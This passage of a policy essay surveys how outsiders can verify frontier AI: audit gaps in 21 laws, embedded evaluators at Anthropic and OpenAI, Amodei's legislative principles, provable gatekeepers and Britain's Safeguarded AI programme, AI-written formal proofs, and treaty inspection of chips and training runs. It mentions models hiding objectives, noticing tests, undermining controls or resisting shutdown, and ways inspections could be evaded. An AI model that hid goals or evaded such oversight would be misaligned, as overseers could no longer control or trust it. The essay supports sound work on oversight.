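Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks in May 2026 to see whether an outsider could check what each one asks developers to show. They rank an outsider's access in five levels, from lowest to highest: only querying the model, also seeing documents, partial access to the model's internals, full access to weights and training data, and checks by the state under its own legal powers. They define an instrument's "audit gap" as the difference between the access that its accepted evidence assumes and the access that evaluators could routinely get under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. They rate an instrument green if there is no gap, amber if special access arrangements could close it, and red if closing it would take access that evaluators do not have at scale.

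| Instrument | Access assumed | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's AI Verify | Testing | Green and amber |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Testing and documents | Amber |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Documents and some access to internals | Red |
| California's SB 53 | Testing and documents | Red |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Full access and documents | Red |

Sixteen of the 21 were amber, and none was entirely green. AI Verify, a testing toolkit with a questionnaire, did best because it mostly covers things that tests can establish, such as whether a system treats two groups differently. Problems arise when a law covers whether a model has a hidden objective or might escape control, but accepts test results and the developer's own documents as evidence. Seth and Sankarapu consider this the common pattern, and their underlying point about testing is hard to dispute.

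The ratings are less well supported. SB 53 is rated red and the EU's rules for systemic risk amber, though both assume the same access. By the review's own definition, SB 53 should have almost no gap, since outsiders can already run tests and read documents. Seth and Sankarapu rate it red because that evidence could not support the claims they think the law implies. Their reading goes beyond the text, which requires a developer to describe its risk assessment honestly but not to prove that its model has no hidden objective. They acknowledge that a company can comply while the gap remains.

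They checked only four of the 21 rows against the original legal text. One of the four was SB 53, which they wrongly say has no civil penalties. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The mistake does not affect the question of access, but it is a reason to be cautious about the 17 rows they took from secondary sources. Both authors work for Lexsi Labs, an interpretability company that would benefit if regulators began to ask for evidence from inside models.

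Under this fairly modest proposal, a developer would volunteer a specific claim, for instance that its model refuses to help design biological weapons, and support it with three kinds of internal evidence. A linear probe would have to recognise dangerous requests from the model's internal activity. "Activation patching" would test whether one part of the model is responsible for the refusals, by replacing the activity in that part and seeing whether the refusals stop. The developer would also have to show that the mechanism appeared during safety training. An outside verifier would repeat all three on sealed hardware, within a fixed limit on computing, and publish the result even if the claim failed.

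Probes and small-scale patching are feasible today on models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but Seth and Sankarapu accept that full patching in sealed hardware is not yet feasible for models above about 400 billion. They also accept that a developer might train a model to produce the expected internal signals without those signals controlling anything. Using three methods makes this harder but not impossible. In the earlier formula, the scheme would raise *K*, the cost of getting an opaque model through the test, and lower *q*, but it would not require anyone to build a different kind of model.

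The case for inspecting a model's internals is strongest where problems don't show in its outputs. Seth and Sankarapu cite work on reasoning models in which a probe showed that the inclination to refuse a harmful request fell sharply just before the answer began. They also cite a contest to find an objective that a model's makers had deliberately hidden in it. Teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team that had no access to the training data. It is unclear how much of the advantage came from the tools and how much from the data, but the result is good evidence for giving outsiders more access of every kind.

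### Evaluators inside the company

Since the autumn of 2026, some outsiders have had much more access than the review assumed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this access. Evaluators previously tested a finished model shortly before release. But a company may use a dangerous model internally long before then, and the risk also depends on how well the company monitors it. A model may also notice that it is being tested. Apollo, a nonprofit turned company that studies deception by AI, argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

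In October, Anthropic began giving staff of the evaluator METR access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that there are six of them and that the company cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can see the private evidence and give the public their reasoned conclusions.

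In METR's first large study under close access, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal figures on benchmark scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

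The arrangement can produce disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report could not have argued this with much authority. Readers still have to take part of METR's work on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers.

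OpenAI's version is narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire as the assessors. Transluce has six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. The team will examine training, test results and OpenAI's internal use of the models, and ask whether anyone would notice the relevant reasoning.

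OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme does not keep that promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers said the same. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by early December Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot and that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite answer. Apollo has the right to explain those limits publicly, which is valuable because it lets readers tell an inconclusive result from a reassuring one.

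Embedded evaluators mostly check the company. They can find out whether it ran the tests it describes, whether its monitors cover every use of a model and whether its staff privately disagree with its published claims. None of these checks requires a readable model, so a developer can become much easier to trust without changing its architecture. If buyers and regulators accept an evaluator's report as sufficient, an opaque model is more likely to pass, which reduces the advantage of a verifiable one.

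Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does, and that aim shows the limit of such access. If Anthropic cannot read the reasons for a model's behaviour, an evaluator with an employee's access will not be able to either. Orgad and colleagues argue that alignment "cannot be fully established without interpretability", because it concerns what a model is trying to achieve. Embedded access could help with part of this, because a firm such as Goodfire might use it to apply methods that need the model's weights. That would reward a developer whose models are easier to read, since evaluators could reach firmer conclusions about them in the same few months.

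### Amodei's principles for legislation

Anthropic's chief executive has proposed making embedded evaluation compulsory. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for a federal law:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside bodies would test every frontier model. The government could block a release, and could also block training or internal use.
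3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A much more capable model could not help to build its successors until a waiting period had passed, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei wants the rules to be compulsory because one reckless company could endanger everyone even if all the others behaved well. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats intend to make AI regulation a priority when they take control of Congress in January. One of the academics he interviewed expects President Trump to veto anything they pass. Anthropic has meanwhile adopted a 14-day waiting period of its own.

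In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, supports the assessments, tests and evaluators but thinks the plan would slow development too little. In Lifland's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Lifland would rather pause AI research soon and negotiate an international slowdown.

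Amodei writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on "how well we can look inside it", but none of the five principles requires developers to make that easier. Every company would have to admit embedded evaluators, so doing so would give none of them an advantage. The power to block models is most likely to reward legible design. Lifland supports that power but expects contested judgement calls, because the science of risk assessment is immature. A developer that could prove a relevant limit on its system, or let the agency look inside it, would leave less to judgement and might get approval more reliably.

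Suppose a new model would earn $20 billion if approved, and the developer puts the chance of approval at 90 per cent for an opaque version and 96 per cent for a readable one. The extra six percentage points are worth $1.2 billion. If the readable version's weaker performance would lose a tenth of the sales, or $2 billion, the developer would still choose the opaque version. And if the agency relied on behavioural tests and the evaluators' opinion of the company, both versions would have the same chance of approval, and the readable one would lose its $1.2 billion advantage.

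A shorter waiting period could be a more dependable reward. A law might let a model that evaluators can read begin helping with research sooner than an opaque one, and two or three months is a long time for a company that is improving its models at twice its former rate. Amodei would let a qualified agency lengthen the wait substantially, but does not propose shortening it for readable models. Shortening the wait would be risky, because it would speed up the research that the wait is meant to slow, based on a readability test that nobody has written yet.

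## Guaranteed safe AI and the British Safeguarded AI programme

Amodei's plan would let a government agency block a new model, but it doesn't specify what evidence should be enough for approval. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI want developers to show a mathematical limit on the harm that a system can do. This is a much harder test than any certificate in the earlier proposals, but a developer could pass it with an opaque model. The British government has put £59 million into trying to make such guarantees practical, and has since changed what it wants the money to achieve.

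### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues compare today's AI testing with early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Once engineers understood the theory better, the failure rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of dangerous AI systems to offer figures of the same kind.

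The figure comes from the verifier, which may prove that the system never breaks its specification, or may prove an upper limit on the probability that it does. Either result holds only in the world that the world model describes. The framework grades the world model, the specification and the verifier by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Part | Low levels | Middle levels | High levels |
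|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, or a black-box simulator | Models of cause and effect, tested or fully audited by experts | A model proved consistent with the laws of physics, or a rule that holds in every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | Human judges, or a rule in plain English that a black-box AI interprets | Formal rules for limited properties, or rules that rely on learned concepts or on parts that AI wrote and people audited | Formal rules for safety in general, or for everything that people want |
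| Verifier (0–10) | Tests, including automated attacks | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever | A known limit on what the sampling has missed, or a proven limit on the chance of failure |

The framework's definition allows guarantees that become exact only if the computer runs forever, but Dalrymple and colleagues say a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. A good verifier cannot make up for a poor world model, because even a flawless proof that uses a black-box simulator shows only that the system is safe in the simulator.

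One system can combine different levels. For example, engineers can model a self-driving car's sensors precisely, but they cannot predict what a pedestrian will do, so they can describe everything a pedestrian might do and prove that the car is safe in every case.

Errors in the world model also add up over time. If the model has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers 100 steps should have at least a 90 per cent chance of holding in reality. Over 1,000 steps, that minimum falls to 37 per cent. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an operator could run a system for a limited period and then verify it again, which would also make each proof easier.

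One reason to model an AI system's surroundings and leave the system itself opaque is that a description of the surroundings may be simpler than a readable version of the system. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that in some fields the readable system may be easier to produce.

### Proof as a condition of deployment

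Dalrymple and colleagues would require developers to demonstrate that a system is safe once it passes some threshold of risk or capability, but they do not set the threshold. Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), a proposal from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, sets thresholds using five tiers. A system's tier depends on how many of three properties it has to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre's proposed strict liability applies to systems that combine all three.

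| Tier | Systems | Condition of deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | None |
| 1 | Strong in one, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | A safety audit, including attacks by testers with and without access to the internals |
| 2 | Strong in two, such as OpenAI's o3 model | A study by the company, approved by the national authority, that limits the risk of major harm |
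| 3 | Strong in all three | Formal verification, certified by the national authority |
| 4 | Above a fixed limit on computing | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the limit |

Tier 2 follows the practice in nuclear power, where American regulators approve a plant only if a study estimates the yearly risk of a meltdown at below one in a million. In tier 3, the proof must cover cybersecurity, resistance to misuse and a kill switch that nobody can remove. It must also show that the system will never resist being turned off.

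The institute placed o3 in tier 2 in February 2025, but the best agents have probably reached tier 3 since then. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, working alone, rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, which would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. Nobody can prove that such a model would never resist being turned off. A government that adopted the tiers now would take the most capable agents off the market until someone found a proof. The institute expects strict standards to push companies to find one.

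As with Aguirre's safe harbour for passive systems, a company could avoid the proof requirement by making its agent ask a person to approve each important step. That might move the product down to tier 2, where a study of the risk is enough.

The institute also differs from Dalrymple and colleagues over what a proof should cover. It hopes that AI will soon write ordinary, provable code that can replace "unverifiable black-box neural networks", whereas Dalrymple and colleagues would accept the neural network as long as a verifier approves its output.

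### A gatekeeper for a water tank

Suppose an AI model controls the water level in a tank. Let *x* be the distance of the level above or below its target. The specification requires *x* to stay between −10 and 10. At each step the model proposes an action *u*, which adds or removes water. Rain and demand then change the level by a further amount *d*, at most 1 in either direction. The next value of *x* is *x* + *u* + *d*. That formula and the limit on *d* make up the whole world model.

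The gatekeeper allows the model's action only if

−9 ≤ *x* + *u* ≤ 9

If the level is 7 and the model proposes adding 3, the total is 10, so the gatekeeper blocks the action and a backup controller has to take over. Doing nothing is safe at a level of 7, but at 9.5 a disturbance of 1 would take the level to 10.5. The backup therefore does nothing when the level is within 9 of zero and otherwise moves it one unit towards zero. This action passes the gatekeeper's test from any safe level.

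The proof is by induction, which means showing that if the tank is safe at one step, it must also be safe at the next. Suppose *x* is now between −10 and 10. The action that takes effect, whether it comes from the model or the backup, keeps *x* + *u* between −9 and 9. The disturbance *d* is between −1 and 1. Adding the two ranges gives

−10 ≤ *x* + *u* + *d* ≤ 10

The next level is therefore safe, and the same argument applies to every later step, so a tank that starts at a safe level stays safe for as long as it runs. The proof does not depend on how the model chose *u*, so it holds whether the model is capable, faulty or trying to cause a flood.

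Suppose that a storm can change the level by 2. The gatekeeper still allows an action that brings *x* + *u* to 9, and the storm can then raise the level to 11. The proof's logic is still valid, but one of its premises is false, and the gatekeeper cannot detect this in advance. If the engineers had allowed for storms, they could have lowered the gatekeeper's limit from 9 to 8 and given the backup enough power to move the level by 2. The highest possible level would then be 8 + 2 = 10, and the proof would hold.

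To provide that safety, the gatekeeper would have to refuse more of the model's actions. If disturbances can reach *D*, the limit has to be 10 − *D*. An operator who knows little about the weather must assume a large *D* and allow the model few actions, and if *D* is more than 10, no action is provably safe. Better knowledge of the tank's surroundings would therefore improve the product even if the AI model stayed the same.

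The operator can also check the world model while the tank is running by subtracting the predicted level from the measured one to find the actual disturbance. A disturbance of 1.5 when the level is 3 does no damage, but it proves that the assumed limit is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this kind of monitoring, with a backup that can take over, because switching a system off is not always safe. A moving car, for instance, still needs steering.

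A gatekeeper for a power grid would need a far more complex check than comparing a number with 9. The Safeguarded AI programme's 2024 thesis, which Ammann replaced in 2026, describes one possible design. Before each action, a verifier must show that the backup could very probably still bring the system to safety afterwards. If the verifier cannot show this in time, the backup takes over immediately. It can do so safely because the verifier confirmed this at the previous step.

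A law that required gatekeepers would reward whoever supplied the verified parts around the AI model, which are the world model, the backup and the checker. The AI model itself would compete only on performance. A readable model would pass the gatekeeper no more easily than an opaque one, so developers would have no reason to give up performance for readability. Omohundro's provable contracts would have the same effect. This is a sensible result for a waterworks, because the specification covers what the public cares about. The waterworks could also own the gatekeeper and replace the AI model whenever a better one appeared.

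### Surroundings that nobody can model

The tank is easy to model because one number describes it. No adequate world model exists for a system that negotiates contracts or advises patients, and perhaps nobody can build one. Dalrymple and colleagues raise this objection themselves and offer several replies.

Proponents correctly point out that a world model can include its own uncertainty, but the tank example shows that enough uncertainty leaves the AI unable to do anything. They also argue that an accurate world model must be possible if an AI can predict the world well enough to carry out complicated plans reliably, as it does in the most worrying scenarios. But the AI's predictions may exist only in its weights, where no auditor can check them. Finding one route that works is also enough for a plan but not for a guarantee, which has to cover every route.

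Their best reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. A regulator who sees the tank's limit of 1 can ask about storms. If an opaque model has passed many tests instead, the same assumption is hidden in the choice of tests. This is a good reason to prefer the framework where it can be used, but it does not show that a guarantee is possible in any particular field.

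The other main objection is that nobody can write a specification of harm. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on facts about the user's life, and people disagree about borderline cases. A simpler measure that usually tracks harm may stop tracking it once a powerful system optimises for it. The 2024 thesis gives a specification that solves part of the problem, though engineers would still have to define "harmed". It requires a less than 1 in 10,000 chance that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing, so a medical system would not be blamed for a patient whose illness it could not have cured.

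Dalrymple and colleagues answer that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the AI should aim for. This is only partly right, because developers train today's models largely on examples and human judgements, without writing a full definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues add that AI could help by drafting specifications and finding cases where two drafts conflict. A whole system can also be easier to specify than its parts. For example, "the car must not hit anyone" is easier to formalise than a rule for recognising a person in a photograph.

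Their most convincing reply is that many useful systems need no general definition of harm. A machine that makes DNA to order could be proven never to make certain pathogens, and a computer chip could be proven to stop working outside a permitted area. The British programme also began with easier cases, looking for applications that scientists already understood and could predict, where the difficulty came mainly from the number of components.

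### What happened to the £59 million

The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024) reported the programme's launch in April 2024. ARIA wanted AI to have safety guarantees like those in nuclear power and passenger aviation. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, the lead author of the framework. ARIA planned to build a gatekeeper for at least one real task, such as balancing an electricity grid or managing clinical trials, and to beat existing methods on performance and reliability. Dalrymple looked for a task where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

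A successful demonstration was supposed to persuade governments and companies to use the most powerful AI only inside such systems. The 2024 thesis supports this hope with a simple model in which two rivals each choose either a safe design or mainstream AI. Winning the race with mainstream AI and no accident scores 1, and a catastrophic accident scores 0. The thesis assumes that mainstream AI has a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe and the safe design 0.6 per cent, but that for ten years the safe design would earn only 17 per cent of what mainstream AI could. The table shows each rival's expected score.

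| Your choice | Rival chooses the safe design | Rival chooses mainstream AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each player does best by copying the other. If both choose the safe design, neither gains by switching, so an agreement could last without extra rewards, even with an enormous performance gap. If either expects the other to cheat, both will choose mainstream AI.

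The result depends heavily on the 50 per cent chance of catastrophe. A player who put it at 10 per cent would expect about 0.89 from racing against a safe rival, compared with 0.66 from keeping the agreement. With the thesis's other figures unchanged, breaking the agreement has the higher expected value for anyone who puts the risk below about a third. Many governments and companies probably do, and they would need a further reward or penalty to give them a reason to keep the agreement.

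The programme changed direction before it could run the full demonstration. One strand had £18 million to adapt frontier models for building world models, finding proofs and controlling machinery, but ARIA cancelled it shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple says that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so ordinary models would probably soon do most of this work. He also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have rejected every applicant. The £18 million went to the programme's software tools for modelling and proof.

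This was a good reason to stop paying for specialised proof-writers, because general models did become good at writing proofs. It was a weaker reason to cancel the strand's planned work on training neural networks to be easier to certify, since frontier models do not become easier to certify just because they become more capable. That work was the part of the strand most likely to reward a different kind of model. The tools strand still includes research on certificates for neural controllers, but ARIA no longer has a separate project to produce a certifiable version of a frontier model.

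ARIA then dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems such as grids and supply chains. Those projects were meant to show a much safer way to deploy AI than giving the public general access to a chatbot. According to Ammann's programme, fast progress had disproved the assumption that companies might keep high-risk AI from general release. Even if a gatekeeper had worked, customers would already have been used to buying the same abilities without one by the time it was ready.

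Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote in the May 2026 thesis that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to powerful AI, starting with cybersecurity. It is spending £22 million on eight projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android phones. The teams receive research grants, but companies do not lose market access if they ignore the teams' work.

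### Verified software

Software is a good place to start because both objections are weaker there. Ammann's funding call argues that an attacker who can only send data to a computer has a limited set of options, all of which engineers can in principle describe. The world model describes how the processor executes instructions, and a useful specification can be as simple as "the program never writes outside its own memory". This approach does not cover attacks that trick employees or exploit a computer's physical behaviour. The call estimates that purely digital attacks account for 30 to 40 per cent of the total cost of cyberattacks.

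The main precedent is HACMS, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It put formally verified software, including a small operating-system core called seL4, into real vehicles. Professional attackers then spent a long time trying to break in but could not compromise the verified parts, even in a helicopter with a crew. The seL4 proof covers the code itself, which an A1 proof does not, so HACMS is much better evidence that proof improves security than any A1 rating was. Kathleen Fisher, who led the programme, is now ARIA's chief executive.

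ARIA plans to repeat this kind of test every eight weeks. A team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, an independent team attacks it for one, and both results help decide the next target. The attack is a sensible way to find mistakes in the specification, which a proof cannot reveal. Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* proposes a much larger American effort to use AI to rewrite existing software in verifiably secure form.

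The old obstacle to this kind of proof was the labor it required. Kleppmann (2025) reports in *Prediction* that verifying the 8,700 lines of seL4 took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. The funding call gives figures of 27 person-years and 9,300 lines. On Kleppmann's figures, specialists verified about two lines per working day, at the slow end of the estimate from the Orange Book era. Three decades of better tools had done little to reduce the labor.

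### How far AI has cut the cost

AI has changed this quickly. In 2025 tests cited in Ammann's funding call, ordinary language models could write a program and prove it correct for 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proof. In Lean, which automates less, they managed 27 per cent. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) describes a system that, by October 2026, was solving up to 100 per cent of the problems in two of five collections, all in Lean. It sends each part of a proof to whichever AI agent is likely to solve it cheaply, and cost up to 31 per cent less than the best alternative. The problems differ from those in the 2025 tests, so the scores are not directly comparable, but easier problems alone are unlikely to explain such a large improvement.

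Models might also do well by remembering proofs from their training data. *RAIN* (2026) tested an agent on a verified software project published after the underlying model's release. The agent still proved more than 90 per cent of the statements.

The largest demonstration so far is Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Anthropic worked with the verification company Theorem and had Claude prove security properties of 123 widely used open-source libraries. Many such libraries already have "fuzzing" tests, which feed random data to a program and check for crashes. The researchers converted these tests into formal specifications automatically, according to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a report from the Russian software news site OpenNET. Claude then proved that no input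 of up to 64 megabytes could cause a failure. The proofs totalled about 180 million lines and covered the compiled instructions that a processor runs, so they would also reveal any error introduced during compilation. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

The 180 million lines of proof are 900 times as many as seL4 needed, and they cover software whose owners would almost certainly never have paid for verification. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, describes the method as having been too expensive for almost everyone. The line count exaggerates the achievement, though, because AI-written proofs can be very long. Proving the absence of memory errors is also a weaker result than proving, as was done for seL4, that a program does everything its specification requires.

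Estimates of the saving vary enormously, partly because they measure different things:

- Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, looks at OpenAI's 166-page proof about the equations of fluid flow. Cook estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to put it into a form that a computer can check, whereas OpenAI took 17. That is nearly 8,000 times faster, but it compares hours of human work with hours on the clock and leaves out the cost of the computers.
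- Theorem's *lf-lean* describes the translation and verification of 1,276 statements from a textbook. AI handled 97 per cent of them alone, and people spent about two days on the six hardest. Theorem estimates that the whole job would have taken people 2.75 years, roughly 300 times as much human work. Textbook exercises are easier than most commercial software, however.
- *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) puts a price on the computing. At one agent's average of $12.60 per problem, the 70,000 to 140,000 separate statements in seL4's proof would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million.

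If a specialist costs $200,000 a year, seL4's 20 to 27 person-years would have cost between $4 million and $5.4 million. That makes AI only about two to six times cheaper, even if the agent could prove every statement. The AI price dates from July 2026 and has probably fallen since, but this comparison is still the most useful one for a company deciding whether to verify a product, because it is in dollars. The greatest saving may be in time. The Orange Book's vendors lost their customers while they waited for evaluations, and a company that can verify a new version in days avoids that problem.

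People still have to decide what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, most of the difficulty moves to the specification and the model of the program. They describe how an Anthropic engineer asked Claude to describe one of the company's software kits in Lean and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. The bugs were real, but the proofs applied to Claude's description of the software. If that description differs from the code, the code can still be wrong despite the proofs, which was also the weakness of A1. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells help with specifications, but Keles (2026), who is very optimistic about the technology, also warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that formally verified systems can have bugs.

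Cheaper proofs lower the cost of building a gatekeeper, the software that checks an agent's actions, much more than the cost of building a readable model. Like the 123 libraries, a gatekeeper is an ordinary program with rules that people can state. Nobody has proved anything comparable about Claude, the model that wrote the proofs. A developer that wants a verified product can now keep its opaque model, pay for computing time to produce a growing share of the proof, and have its specialists work on the world model and the specification.

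## Treaties that tie permission to inspection

ARIA once hoped for an international consensus on gatekeepers, but none formed. A treaty could still offer the strongest reward, permission to train a model that everyone else is forbidden to train. A country that limits only its own developers may hand the lead to a rival, so each government will want evidence that the others are complying. Unlike a certifier of credit-scoring models, a government will have to collect that evidence from states that may be hiding a violation and have intelligence services to help them.

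### What inspectors would have to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking the work a state declares and ruling out undeclared work. For declared work, inspectors need to know that a model came from the stated code and data and has the properties the treaty requires. Undeclared work could take place on spare capacity in known data centres or at hidden sites. The paper considers only operations that use thousands of AI chips for months, so inspections would not affect ordinary users.

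Suppose a treaty forbids training runs of more than 10²⁷ calculations. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each averaging 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second, would need about 290 days to reach that limit. If inspectors can account for 90 per cent of the chips' working hours over that period, the remaining tenth allows only 10²⁶ calculations, so the site cannot have broken the limit alone. Ten such sites could break it together by pooling their unexplained hours. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists advances in training across many sites among the main difficulties, and warns that inspectors may therefore have to monitor fairly small data centres.

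Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself.

| Layer | What it could show | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | What each chip ran | Secure chips, which may mean replacing existing ones |
| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | Devices at the site that both sides have vetted |
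| Power meters and other sensors | Whether declared work is genuine and explains all the chips' activity | Sensors, saved records and training that inspectors can repeat |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know | Protection for people who report |
| Interviews | What employees know | Access to staff |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and projects | No cooperation from the inspected state |

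None of the six layers requires a particular kind of model. The last three could start soonest because they need no new technology, while the technical layers can probably be evaded until researchers solve several open problems. Layers can also fail together. If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each had a 50 per cent chance of exposing a violation, and failed independently, at least one would succeed 87.5 per cent of the time. But a government that can frighten its engineers into silence would defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews, leaving only intelligence and a 50 per cent chance of exposure.

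Scher and Thiergart organise their survey around three goals: locating chips, ruling out large training runs, and making sure that tests of a model are authentic. Inspectors could locate chips straight away by counting them and installing cameras, if the host country let them in. A chip could also prove its rough location from a distance. A server sends it a question, the chip signs its answer with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than two milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the server. Anyone who extracts the key from the chip can fake its location by sending the answers from somewhere else.

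One favored way to rule out large training runs is to limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything outside the group. Chips that train a model together have to keep sharing corrections to its weights. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, one full exchange is two terabytes, which would take more than two days over a link that carries 10 megabytes per second. The same link could carry written answers to thousands of users. Better compression would shorten the exchange, so inspectors might have to tighten the limit over time. This method constrains the model's design slightly, since the model has to fit on 128 chips, but it works whether or not anyone can interpret the model.

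To keep tests authentic, a protected area of the chip would run only code that both sides had approved, and neither side would see the other's secrets. Inspectors would also confirm that the weights they tested were the ones in use. Existing chips may not be secure enough to keep out a determined state. Even with perfect security, a behavioural evaluation could miss an objective that the model hides.

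Scher and Thiergart discuss one method that does place requirements on the model itself. States could agree on principles that every AI system has to follow, such as refusing to help anyone violate the treaty. They thought this was probably feasible for the models of 2024, after a few years of research, but might be extremely difficult for more capable ones. Even if a developer trained an opaque model to refuse, foreign inspectors would struggle to find out whether it would refuse the developer's own government. Readable internals would help them check, but the treaty would have to require them explicitly.

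### Oversight, infrastructure and proof

In November 2026, researchers from China and several Western countries published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), an account of what the US and Chinese governments could check. The paper describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, infrastructure and proof. Interviews, inspections and embedded evaluators fit most naturally under oversight, and network taps, meters and secure chips under infrastructure. Oversight relies on checking people and records, and infrastructure on checking chips and sites, so a developer can satisfy both with an opaque model.

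Whether a treaty verified by cryptographic proof would favour verifiable architectures depends on what has to be proved. Lawfare suggests verifying a treaty with privacy-preserving cryptography, of which zero-knowledge proofs are one kind. A state would run an agreed program on its secret data and prove that the result was genuine. Usually the proof is about a computation. For example, a developer could prove that its secret weights scored 98 per cent on a safety test, though nobody would know why. But the agreed program could also be a checker of formal proofs. A state could then show that its gatekeeper meets a published specification without revealing the design. Only a system designed to be formally proved could pass that check, so this version would favour a verifiable architecture.

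Nobody is likely to build tools for that check unless governments ask for them. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives examples of claims its tools might verify, such as that a data centre is running a specific model that passed certain tests, or that training follows agreed code and data. Some tools can verify only one kind of claim, so Amodo wants companies and governments to say which claims matter most. Its examples concern a model's history and which model is running, both of which a developer can establish from good records.

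### Replaying a training run

Checking every step of a large training run would require a second data centre as powerful as the first, so inspectors can rerun a random sample instead. The developer divides the run into segments and saves the weights at the end of each one, together with the code, data and settings. Before the inspection, it hands over a digital fingerprint of every record, so that it cannot change the records later without being detected. The inspectors then choose segments at random, rerun each one from its saved starting weights in a data centre that both sides trust, and compare the results with the developer's records.

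Let *f* be the share of segments that the developer has falsified and *n* the number that inspectors replay. The chance that they catch at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

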